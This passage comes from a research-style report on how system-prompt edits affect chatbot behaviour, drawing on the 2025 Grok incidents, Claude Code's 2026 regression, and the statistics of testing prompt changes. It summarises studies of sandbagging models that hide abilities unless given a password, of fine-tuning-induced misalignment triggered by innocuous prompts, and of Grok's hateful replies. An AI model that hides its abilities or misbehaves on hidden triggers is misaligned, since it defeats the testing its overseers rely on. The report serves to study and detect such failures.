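Harmful behavior also spreads differently after fine-tuning than it does under a prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with unmodified versions that were given either a system prompt to act evil or eight examples of evil answers. It used up to 2,000 requests from real chatbot conversations and measured how similar each was to the insecure-code data, based on the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, requests less similar to that data tended to draw less harmful answers, with an average correlation between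 distance and harm of −0.745 across four models. With the evil system prompt, the average was −0.082, which is close to no relationship. With the eight examples it was +0.429, meaning that less similar requests tended to draw more harmful answers.

The average for the evil prompt combines very different results, from −0.663 in one model to +0.693 in another. The prompted models had also never trained on the insecure code, so there was little reason to expect distance from it to matter. Still, someone who knows the training data can use distance from it to partly predict where a fine-tuned model will fail, but that measure does not consistently predict the effects of a prompt.

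Even after fine-tuning, the harm varies from question to question. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that harmlessness scores could range from 73 on some questions to 99 on others, so a model can pass a test that happens to use the easier questions.

A system prompt can also bring out bad behavior learned in training, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Without a system prompt, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. When the researchers added a system prompt containing only an instruction to answer in the form of Python code, the rate rose to 22.3% for models trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for those trained on 90%. The instruction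 was harmless, but it resembled the data from which the models had learned bad behavior.

The same study tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a system prompt that joins, almost word for word, two of the three lines xAI blamed for Grok's behavior in July: those about offending politically correct people and reflecting the post's tone. The prompt caused no misalignment in the unmodified model, but it caused especially high rates in versions fine-tuned on insecure code. Every example in that fine-tuning had carried the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which was meant to stop the bad behavior from spreading to other prompts.

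The two lines were not enough to corrupt a different model, which supports the view that Grok's weights mattered in July. But the test questions were asked without an accompanying post, so the test did not show how the instruction to reflect a post's tone would affect replies to a hostile one.

### Prompts with weak or erratic effects

Many changes to a prompt do very little. The best evidence of this comes from an experiment on sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the input contained a password. Another team tried to find those two by giving the models worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to underperform. It expected the sandbagging models' scores to jump under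 some of them.

This approach failed. One sandbagging model improved less than some of the honest ones, and different honest models responded to different prompts. While the team relied mainly on prompting, it classified only one of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues called prompting "extremely unreliable" for bringing out hidden abilities.

This is good evidence that trained behavior can persist through many prompt changes. It is weaker evidence about Grok's political answers, because the tests had correct answers and did not measure opinions or tone. The first team had also trained its models specifically to escape detection.

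Some of the results support the concern about small edits. Prompts that seemed unrelated to the task sometimes raised the honest models' scores, which the investigators had not expected. The rules also required each sandbagging model to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test when given the password, even though the password gave no help with the task. A few words could therefore change these models' behavior considerably, but the investigators had no way to guess which words.

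Models also differ in how strongly they react. Liu and colleagues found that presenting bad advice as examples to continue made no difference in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. In Usama and Chang's measurements, the average system prompt altered 3.6% of the layers in one small Qwen model and 68.8% in OLMo 2. An edit that was harmless on an operator's old model may therefore cause problems on its replacement.

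### What would make an edit local

An edit is local to a set of requests *A* if *p*(*y* | *s*′, *c*, *x*) is almost equal to *p*(*y* | *s*, *c*, *x*) for every context and every request outside *A*. The surest way to make an edit local is to leave the input unchanged for requests outside *A*. For example, xAI's software could add a passage on voting rules only when a user asks about an election. A question about a collapsed bridge would then produce the same input as before, and the same weights would give the same probabilities. Engineers could test the code that detects election questions, although it would sometimes misclassify a request, such as a question about a mayor who promised to repair the bridge.

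On X, even this doesn't fully contain an edit's effects. If the bot gives an altered answer about an election and someone then asks about the bridge in the same thread, the altered answer is part of the context *c*. Search can also spread the effects beyond the thread, as it did when users asked Grok 4 for its surname.

Stating the condition in the prompt offers less protection. If the prompt says "when asked about elections, cite the electoral commission", the model still receives that instruction when a user asks about bridges. A clear condition should make the instruction easier to ignore when it doesn't apply, but whether the model ignores it depends on the model's weights. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) advises operators to assume that small changes in wording, including headers that other software adds, can change a model's behavior.

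A line's effect can also be hard to predict from its meaning. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, under a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. The models did so at a substantial rate when given the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although a reviewer who read only that line would have expected it to prevent the behavior.

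## How to test a prompt edit before release

Even weeks of testing can miss a harmful line in a system prompt, as Anthropic found in April 2026 with Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Opus 4.7, the company's newest model at the time, tended to write at length. To shorten its answers, engineers added an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses within 100 words unless the task required more detail. (A tool call is a step in which the model runs a command or opens a file.)

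According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal tests showed no regression, and the line went live with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating complaints that users had been making about Claude Code since early March, engineers ran ablations on the system prompt with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

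The line only limited the length of the agent's text, but it made the agent worse at programming. Anthropic had noted that Opus 4.7's long answers helped it with hard problems, so a word limit may have removed some useful reasoning along with the padding. Anthropic did not confirm this explanation. It wrote that the line hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but didn't list those changes or say whether they were in the prompt during the weeks of testing. If they weren't, the tests could have missed harm that the line caused only in combination with them.

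Two other changes made the complaints hard to interpret. From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code used a lower default setting for how long the model reasons. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and when staff tried to reproduce it, an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions. Anthropic now wants more of its employees to use the exact public version.

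In the Grok update of July 2025, xAI may have deployed a different system prompt from the one it tested. The company says it tests the bot's system prompt before release, but upstream code later added eleven retired lines. Testers can guard against this by running a few sample requests through the exact software they plan to release, saving the assembled inputs, and comparing them with those from the current version.

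### How a 3% drop can go unnoticed

Anthropic's original evaluations may have lacked the kind of task that the length limit affected, or may have included too few questions of that kind to distinguish a small drop from chance. The company hasn't published enough detail to settle this, but testers can calculate how many questions they need to detect such a drop.

The usual approach is to put the same questions to the model under both prompts and subtract the old score from the new one for each question. This removes much of the noise, because a hard question is usually hard under both prompts. If *v* is the variance of these differences and *δ* is the average change the tester wants to detect, the required number of questions is:

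*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / *δ*²

The first constant limits false alarms to 5%, and the second gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size *δ*. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example with *v* = 1/9 and *δ* = 0.03, a change of three percentage points, which requires about 969 questions. With 200 questions and the same variance, a tester would detect that change only about a quarter of the time. Halving the size of the change to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed.

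Random variation in the model's answers increases *v*. In another example from the same work, 198 questions with one answer each can reliably detect only changes of at least 13.2 points. Generating ten answers to each question under each prompt lowers this minimum to 7.5 points. *evalci* (2026) reanalyzed a large public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

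Running more evaluations also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tester runs 20 independent evaluations and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Anthropic's result is more convincing than a single drop because scores on the same evaluation fell for two models, though the company gave no error bars.

An overall average can also hide a regression in one kind of task. Suppose 800 of 1,000 tests pass with the old prompt and 800 pass with the new one. Passes on the 50 tests about deleting files could still have fallen from 45 to 30, offset by 15 more passes elsewhere. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a system that tests groups of related cases. The system forms groups in which the old version mostly succeeds or mostly fails, runs a few cases from each group on the new version, and uses logs of the agent's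 steps to rank the groups by how likely they are to have become worse.

On software repair tasks, this ranking placed the affected groups higher than a random order did, but a random order is easy to beat. The method also depends on detailed logs of an agent's work, and a bot that writes one short reply generates less log data. xAI could still apply the basic idea without detailed logs by grouping its test threads by subject and tone and reporting a separate result for each group.

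### Rare failures

Some failures are too rare for a random sample to reveal. Suppose 1% of the threads in which users tag Grok are extremist, and an edited prompt makes the bot post something hateful in 20% of those and never anywhere else. The overall failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.2%, or about 200 hateful replies in 100,000.

If each test has a probability *p* of producing a failure, the chance that one test produces none is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent tests all produce none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

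1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To have at least a 95% chance of seeing the problem once or more, a tester needs *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), where *n* is the number of threads tested and *p* is the chance that the problem appears in any one of them. With *p* = 0.002, that is 1,497 random threads. If the tester uses only extremist threads, *p* rises to 0.2 and 14 threads are enough. With 14 random threads, the tester would see the problem less than 3% of the time.

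If a prompt edit causes failures in a small fraction *p* of responses, a tester needs about 3/*p* random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. So if 300 random tests produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which may be unacceptable for a public bot.

Targeting the extremist threads makes the test about a hundred times smaller, but the tester has to guess in advance which threads will cause trouble. A tester who read the line about offending politically correct people might think of threads with slurs in them, but would be less likely to think of a screenshot of a woman whose surname sounds Jewish, which led to the best-known reply of July. Targeted tests would have been even less likely to catch the May incident, because it affected replies to unrelated posts, such as kitten videos, that nobody would think to target. Random sampling would have worked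 better in that case. If even one reply in ten mentioned South Africa, 29 random tests would have had a 95% chance of including one. A tester therefore needs both targeted and random samples.

One failure also doesn't show that the edit caused it. Suppose the old prompt already produced hateful replies in 2% of extremist threads. Fourteen such threads would then produce at least one failure about a quarter of the time, even without the edit. To show that an increase from 2% to 20% is unlikely to be chance, the tester would need roughly 50 extremist threads under each prompt, which is still a small test.

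Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical test sets contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models process billions a day. They developed a way to estimate failures too rare to appear in the test set. For each request, they measured the probability of a harmful answer, which can be above zero even when the first reply is a refusal. If the requests have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). A few requests often contribute most of the risk. The researchers fitted a trend to the ten riskiest requests in a sample and extended it to estimate how risky the worst request in a much larger set would be.

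One study used 900 requests to predict the risk, among 90,000, that a model would give instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. That margin is wide, but the forecast is more informative than finding no failures in the sample. A prompt tester could make such a forecast under both the old and the new prompt and see whether the worst cases had become more likely to go wrong. But the method assumes that the test requests resemble those in actual use, so a sample without extremist threads is little help in predicting how the bot will behave in them.

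### Testing for any difference at all

Counting failures requires a definition of failure. A permutation test needs no such definition, because it checks only whether the answers under two prompts differ by more than chance. Levin and colleagues designed one to detect whether a service was using a particular system prompt, for example one copied from a competitor. Kröger and Barkett adapted it to look for ideological steering. The test has five steps:

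1. Ask the model each question several times under the old prompt and equally often under the new one.
2. Convert each answer to an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers get similar lists.
3. Average the embeddings for each prompt and measure how similar the two averages are.
4. For each question, mix the answers from both prompts, divide them at random into two equal groups, and calculate the similarity of the new averages. Repeat this many times.
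5. Count how often the shuffled groups are at least as dissimilar as the real ones. If this happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, conclude that the prompts differ.

If the edit had no effect, the answers grouped by prompt would look like any groups made by shuffling the answers between the two prompts. Shuffling within each question keeps the subjects balanced. Otherwise, one group might get more answers about religion and the other more about taxes, and the averages would differ for that reason alone.

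The test needs more than one question or a good number of answers. With one question and three answers under each prompt, there are 20 ways to divide the six answers into an "old" and a "new" group. Even if the real division gives the least similar averages, swapping the two groups gives an equally low similarity, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 10%. With a second question there are 20 × 20 = 400 divisions, and the p-value can be as low as 2/400, or 0.5%.

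Kröger and Barkett tried this on Grok 4 with five questions, such as how schools should teach history and whether laws should protect religious expression in public institutions. They compared xAI's published system prompt with a version they had rewritten to favor a conservative Christian worldview. The test detected the difference in all 37 comparisons. It raised no false alarms in 13 further comparisons that used the same prompt both times.

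This result is limited because all 37 comparisons used the same altered prompt. They show that the test can reliably detect that edit, but not that it can detect others. The edit was also artificial and fairly heavy. It instructed Grok to prefer answers in line with "traditional values" and "Judeo-Christian ethics", and it changed several existing instructions. Kröger and Barkett couldn't use the real edit of May 2025 because xAI never released it. The 13 controls are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, since a test with a 5% rate would produce no false alarms in 13 comparisons about half the time. Kröger and Barkett's experiments with other models add some support. Across all their experiments, including the one with Grok, the test raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons.

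The test also missed a few real edits. Among edits that added one of twenty religious outlooks to a short, neutral prompt, it missed 4 of 77 for each of two OpenAI models and 1 of 77 for Claude Sonnet 4.

A positive result doesn't show that the difference matters, since even typing errors in a system prompt can produce one. A company that blocked every edit with a detectable effect could hardly change its prompt. The test can also miss a harmful edit. If an edit makes 0.2% of replies hateful and doesn't change the rest, a sample of 200 replies will contain no hateful ones about two-thirds of the time, and a single one would barely change the average.

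Changes in opposite directions may also partly cancel out, because the test averages over all questions. When The New York Times replayed Grok's saved prompts, answers about the economy tended to move right while many answers on social issues moved left. A tester could reduce this problem by running the permutation test separately for each subject.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that ignores small differences. It scores every reply from 0 to 1 for one named behavior, such as toxicity, and the tester decides in advance how far the scores may move (the tolerance). The calculation works like a series of bets on whether scores from the old and new versions can be told apart. An imaginary gambler starts with $1, and each new batch of replies multiplies the gambler's money by an amount that depends on how well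 the bets turned out. If the real change is within the tolerance, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the tester concludes that the behavior has changed too much if the gambler gets there.

For example, if every batch multiplied the money by 1.5, it would pass $20 after the eighth batch. The 5% limit holds no matter how often the tester checks, so a clearly bad edit can fail early, before the full test is finished. In an ordinary statistical test, checking after every batch would produce extra false alarms.

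Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small models by fine-tuning them. With its tolerance for change set to zero and up to 2,000 replies, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. But the tester still has to choose the behavior to measure, the scoring method and the tolerance.

### Describing side effects that nobody predicted

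Once a test has found a difference, someone has to work out what it is. Reading thousands of pairs of answers is slow, and readers tend to notice what they already expect. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) had other language models do this work and checked the models' conclusions statistically.

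Both versions of the model answer a large bank of questions, grouped by subject. For each group, a strong model reads about 20 answers from each version and describes in a few sentences how they differ. A cheaper model then receives this description and a series of answers to questions the first model wasn't shown. Without being told which version wrote each answer, it scores how well the answer fits one version rather than the other.

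If the description is accurate and specific, the scores should separate the two versions. Pope and colleagues measured this separation with the AUC, the probability that a random answer from one version scores higher than a random answer from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. They kept only the descriptions that passed a statistical test corrected for the number of descriptions tried, then summarized the recurring themes.

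The first experiment used a prompt edit that told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer like a person with a particular trait, such as being politically conservative, a Hindu or interested in music, without mentioning the instruction. It covered 36 traits, with four runs for each, and compared the answers with those of the same model without the instruction. The search for side effects used statements about the other 35 traits, grouped by trait. On average, 34.6 of the 35 groups produced a description that passed the test, with an average AUC of 0.94.

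In one example, the model had to say whether it would agree that same-sex attraction is natural. Without a persona, it answered as a neutral AI and cited scientific understanding. With the Hindu persona, it discussed the Vedas and righteous conduct. The procedure correctly described the second version as answering from a Hindu perspective, even though the statement did not mention religion.

In every run, at least one unrelated group produced a description of the actual trait. On average, 65% of the unrelated groups did. The rate varied widely between traits. It was 88% for a desire to influence the world and 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model was reluctant to play a character with that view. Statements about LGBTQ rights were also among the best for revealing other traits, exposing 87% of them, so a useful test question doesn't need to resemble the edit.

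These results are good evidence that a line about a character can change answers on many subjects and that an automated method can describe the change. But the edits were blunt, and the researchers chose traits that are easy to see in an answer. If an edit were subtler, such as a request for shorter text, the descriptions might mention only the length.

Pope and colleagues also examined three changes to model weights rather than prompts. These cases show how much the results depend on the bank of questions. The table gives the number of descriptions that passed the test, averaged over three runs.

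| Change to the model | Statements of opinion (135 groups) | Openings of Wikipedia sentences (50 groups) | Questions about misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

A model altered to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter left blanks or made factual errors more often than the original when completing sentences from Wikipedia. The effect was mild, with an average AUC of 0.59. A tester who used only statements of opinion would have found no side effects.

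A yes-or-no test can miss changes that appear in longer answers. Pope and colleagues found that editing ten facts in a model hardly changed how likely it was to agree with the statements of opinion. In longer answers, however, the edited model often drifted to Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits had made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the answer to a question about where a man named Abel Seyler died. Anyone who tests Grok only with multiple-choice political questions could miss a similar drift in its explanations.

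A description that passes the test can still be partly wrong, because it may combine several differences and the cheaper model can identify the version from just one of them. The number of descriptions that pass also depends on which model is used for this step. For the edited facts, an average of 29.3 descriptions per question bank passed with one model and 14.0 with another. The method looks for typical differences, so it can miss the rare failures that made Grok notorious. The questions also came without a thread above them, so a test of the bot on X would have to add threads.

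Fees for the outside models are about nine cents per description, so a run with 135 groups would cost around $12, plus the expense of generating the answers. That is cheap enough for important prompt edits, though Pope and colleagues recommend the method for detailed audits, not constant monitoring.

### Checking the tests themselves

A test that finds no change is only informative if it could have detected one. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) checked his test much as laboratories check a scale with known weights. He first compared a model with itself, where the true difference is zero, to measure how much the results vary by chance. From that variation, he calculated the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time. He then fine-tuned the model on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers, to find how large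 that share had to be before the test detected a change.

Kaplan used 35 questions from a standard benchmark to test whether a model refused requests it should refuse. This set could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 percentage points, so a tester who found no significant change could have missed a fall in refusals from 90% to 80%. A larger set of 180 questions tested whether the model seeks power or resources for itself. It could detect changes of about 3 points when the model nearly always gave the desired answer, but the smallest detectable change rose to about 6.5 to 11 points when the answers varied more.

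Most of the noise came from random variation in the tested model's answers, not from the model that scored them, so adding questions would have improved the test more than using a better scorer.

The reasoning setting mattered even more. Kaplan trained one model on data in which 75% of the medical answers were harmful. When it reasoned before answering, its answers to the questions about power and resources were almost as good as those of a version trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the desired answer about 30 percentage points less often. Kaplan changed the model's weights, not its prompt, so the gap may be a different size for prompt edits. But Grok 3 and Claude Code both let users or operators adjust reasoning, and passing a test under one setting doesn't show that a prompt edit would pass under the others.

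xAI could calibrate its tests in the same way, with a known bad prompt in place of known bad training. It has a good candidate, the three lines it blamed for the July replies. If its tests can't distinguish a prompt with those lines from one without them, they are too weak to clear a milder edit.

### A test sequence

These methods can cover for one another's weaknesses. Suppose xAI wants to make the bot on X livelier by adding the instruction "keep it engaging" to its system prompt. It should decide in advance which results would stop the release, since it is easy to explain away a bad result afterward. It could then test the edit in this order:

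1. Run sample requests through the software planned for release and compare the assembled inputs with the current ones. The only difference should be the new instruction. This step needs no replies from the model, so there is little reason to skip it.

2. Calibrate the tests. Compare the current prompt with itself to measure the noise, then add the three lines from July to check that the tests notice them. Record the smallest change they can detect, with reasoning on and off if the bot can use both settings.

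3. Run a fixed set of important cases and past failures under both prompts. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends such a set and looks for specific problems, such as weaker refusals or new factual errors, without requiring identical wording. Report the results by group. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* also recommends publishing changes in length and hedging next to accuracy, which would help to separate a livelier tone from worse answers.

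4. Test threads that seem dangerous for this particular edit. An instruction to be engaging could encourage the bot to join in with racist jokes, flatter conspiracy theorists or make light of a suicide threat. With 20 such categories and 50 threads in each, the test needs 1,000 threads under each prompt.

5. Draw 1,500 ordinary threads at random and collect replies under both prompts. Count the failures and run a permutation test for each subject. With the 1,000 dangerous threads, this comes to 5,000 replies in total.

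6. If the permutation test finds a difference, use the method of Pope and colleagues to describe it. A person should then judge whether the change is acceptable. If the descriptions mention, say, more confident medical advice, write new threads about medicine and return to step 4. The new threads have to be different from those that produced the description, or the test may only confirm a chance pattern.

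7. If a problem appears, use ablations to find its source. Remove the new instruction, then remove the older lines that might interact with it, alone and in pairs. "Keep it engaging" may be harmless until it meets an instruction to reflect the tone of the post. In that case xAI could keep either line, but not both, and would have to run the affected tests again on whichever version it chose.

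## When a prompt edit should require a new evaluation

Tests can stop a bad edit only if the company knows when to run them. After the May 2025 incident, xAI promised to review every prompt change, publish its prompts and monitor Grok around the clock. Less than two months later, the worst of the July replies followed a software update that nobody had intended as a prompt edit.

### How the May remedies fared in July

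The promised review of prompts did not cover the code that added the retired instructions in July. A code review might not have found them either, because the update triggered that code, possibly without changing it. Code review also missed the Claude Code bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. When Anthropic later had its models review the same change with access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

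Publishing the prompts didn't help either. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, wrote in the Hacker News discussion *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt* that the changes xAI blamed for the July incident never appeared in its public repository. Willison had found the same for the line about political correctness.

Willison proposed updating the public copy of the prompt automatically whenever xAI deploys a new one, which would fix the delays and omissions of a manual process. But if the software only copied the prompt file, the public would still have seen nothing unusual on 7 July. The software would have to publish the operator's text as the model receives it, after all other code has run.

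xAI was nevertheless more open than most of its competitors. According to Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), its repository covered the assistant, the bot on X, the button that explains posts and the text it adds to requests through the developer interface. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic did for its apps, but left out the descriptions of tools that the model also receives. Willison (2026), in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, called Anthropic the only major laboratory that publishes the prompts of its chat products, so he either overlooked xAI's repository or no longer counted it.

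The third remedy, monitoring, begins only when replies are already public, and in July hours passed before xAI's staff noticed them.

### Questions from Congress

In their 21 July letter, the U.S. Senate and House members asked which "checks and measures" xAI had put in place after May to prevent unreviewed prompt changes. They also asked whether the May edit had gone through a different process from other updates, and whether xAI planned any version of Grok, such as a "conspiracy" one, in which antisemitic comments would count as a feature.

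Senator Jacky Rosen, who led the letter, said at a hearing later that year that xAI had "failed to answer any of our questions" (Office of Senator Jacky Rosen, *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit*).

xAI did reply to a different letter, from a group of House members led by Tom Suozzi, Don Bacon and Josh Gottheimer. Jewish Insider obtained the reply, which Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, sent in August 2025. Lim called the July episode "a bug, plain and simple" and wrote that it involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. This is xAI's most direct denial that retraining played a part, though the published excerpts include no records to support it.

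Lim also insisted that xAI conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update to Grok. She said the bug "deviated sharply" from xAI's processes, which suggests that the 7 July update bypassed them. She reported that xAI had added further tests before release. In the quoted passages, she doesn't identify the step that failed or the tests that were added.

### Tying a safety result to a configuration

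An evaluation supports the claim that a bot with a particular configuration gives unacceptable replies at no more than a certain rate on threads like those in the test set. If xAI has no record of that configuration, or can't tell whether it is still running, nobody knows whether the result still applies.

| Part of the record | What it would contain for the bot on X |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights, with the settings for randomness and reasoning |
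| Assembled instructions | All text from the operator, including anything that upstream code adds |
| Tools | Each tool, its description and what the model may do with it |
| Retrieval settings | The sources searched, the number of results and the instructions for the search step |
| Filters | The version of each filter and the score at which it blocks a reply |
| Test conditions | The threads and saved search results used in the evaluation, with dates |

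Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about tools, and share them with incident investigators. They treat the system prompt and the scaffolding around the model as separate possible causes. By that distinction, the May incident came from a fault in the prompt, and the July incident came from a fault in the scaffolding, which put old text into the prompt.

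Software can check whether a tested configuration is still running. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one letter of the text almost certainly produces a different code. xAI could store the hashes of the instructions it had tested, calculate the hash of the instructions used for each live reply, and hold back the reply if that hash was not on the approved list.

The hash has to be calculated from the assembled instructions, at the last step before they reach the model. A hash of the prompt file would have stayed the same on 7 July, even though the assembled instructions changed with the first reply after the update.

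The hash also has to leave out text that is supposed to vary, such as the thread or the date. A hash that included the date would change every day, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. A company building on someone else's model may also be unable to record its own full configuration, because the provider may add text that the company can't see. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's developer interface and got the right answer, although he hadn't supplied it. OpenAI was apparently adding a hidden prompt with the date in it.

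However, a hash that left out all variable text would miss some changes to the operator's instructions. Grok's templates have slots that software fills with instructions, and the restored lines could have been added through one of them. The hash should therefore include any slot that holds text from the operator and exclude only those for users' posts, search results and routine values such as the date.

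If a configuration's hash is unknown, nobody has tested that configuration, but it may be harmless. Even a tested configuration may produce unsafe replies, because live threads and search results may differ from those in the tests.

### The four edits compared

The table compares the three Grok incidents with the length limit that made Claude Code worse at programming. The last column is a judgment made in hindsight.

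| Edit | Apparent scope | Observed reach | Check that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Sources saying that Musk or Trump spreads misinformation | Answers about who spreads misinformation | A second person reading the line before release |
| Grok, May 2025 | One political topic (wording unpublished) | Replies about baseball, television, software and kittens | A few dozen ordinary threads chosen at random |
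| Grok, July 2025 | None, since nobody meant to change the prompt | Praise of Hitler, antisemitic remarks and instructions for violence | Comparing the assembled input before and after the update |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | Length of the agent's text | A 3% drop on one evaluation, in two models | The broader evaluations and line-by-line ablations that Anthropic ran afterward |

The apparent scope matched the observed reach only in February, and nobody has published a test of whether that line affected other answers.

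People got the first two edits past the company's checks, so better tests alone would not have stopped either edit. The deployment software would have had to refuse any configuration without a test result and prevent any one person from overriding that refusal.

### What the laws require

The main laws on advanced AI models did not yet apply in July 2025. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin a year later, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review.

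The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", a category that includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A prompt edit involves no training, so it can't push a model over that threshold. Providers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Its safety chapter applies to models and not to AI systems, and the bot on X, with its prompt, search and filters, is a system. But companies that sign the code accept that they should consider the surrounding software, as far as they can foresee it, when they assess a model's risks.

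They also agree to give the EU's AI Office their system prompt as part of a Model Report. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that this covers the prompt for every system the company runs on the model. Chan points out that an instruction to take a non-partisan view of loaded political questions appeared in Grok 4's chat prompt but not in its prompt for the developer interface. The instruction might reduce the risk of manipulation, so an official who saw only one prompt could misjudge the model. Chan also suggests checking submitted prompts against copies that outsiders have extracted, in case a company isn't using the text it filed.

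Chan's reading is not official, and even if it is right, a duty to disclose a prompt would not require testing each edit. An edit would make the copy of the prompt in the Model Report out of date. The case for a new assessment would be stronger if the edit removed something that had made the risk acceptable. For example, if Grok refused to help with nerve agents mainly because of one line in its prompt, deleting that line would undermine the earlier assessment, while an edit that made the bot ruder probably would not.

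The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The law leaves each large developer to explain how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

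It is unclear whether a new prompt could count as a modified version of a model. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including later fine-tuning, which suggests that a modified version means new weights. But it defines an AI model more generally as a "machine-based system" that infers what to produce from its input, and a bot together with its prompt could fit that description.

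The assessments SB 53 requires cover catastrophic risk, a category too narrow to include the harm Grok did. The law defines it as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The law also counts unauthorized modification as a reportable incident, but only if the modification is to a model's weights and someone dies or is injured. The May edit would have met neither condition.

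### What company policies require

xAI wrote a safety framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and issued another in June 2026. Neither sets a criterion for when a Grok model has been substantially modified. In the newer one, xAI (2026) commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year. It "may" also run smaller evaluations in four situations:

- when it releases an updated model
- after a serious incident
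- if the model's use or its integration into xAI's systems materially increases risk
- if xAI has reason to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has materially changed

A prompt edit could fall under the last two, but only if someone already suspects that it is dangerous. These triggers are therefore least likely to apply to the edits that most need testing. Nobody at xAI is known to have suspected on the night of 7 July that the code update would change the bot's instructions. The only trigger likely to apply would have been the one for a serious incident, after the replies were public.

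xAI's description of its safeguards is a better argument for testing prompts. Both frameworks list system prompts as a way to enforce refusals. In the earlier one, xAI (2025) also said it used the system prompt to tell its models not to deceive users, and it set two limits for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure. If a model passed with those instructions in its prompt, the result may not hold after someone edits them. The 2026 framework omits these limits.

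*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with similar policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These policies mainly concern severe harms such as weapons development and large cyberattacks, so an edit that only made a chatbot offensive would be unlikely to trigger an assessment. It is less clear whether an edit that weakened refusals to help build weapons would trigger one. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or clear authority to make decisions. Without these, the staff who want to release an edit may also end up deciding whether it needs a new assessment.

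Companies also don't always follow their policies. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI violated its August 2025 policy almost immediately after publishing it, when it released Grok Code Fast 1. SB 53 now requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, but a company whose framework says only that it "may" run a test can skip the test with little risk of violating the framework.

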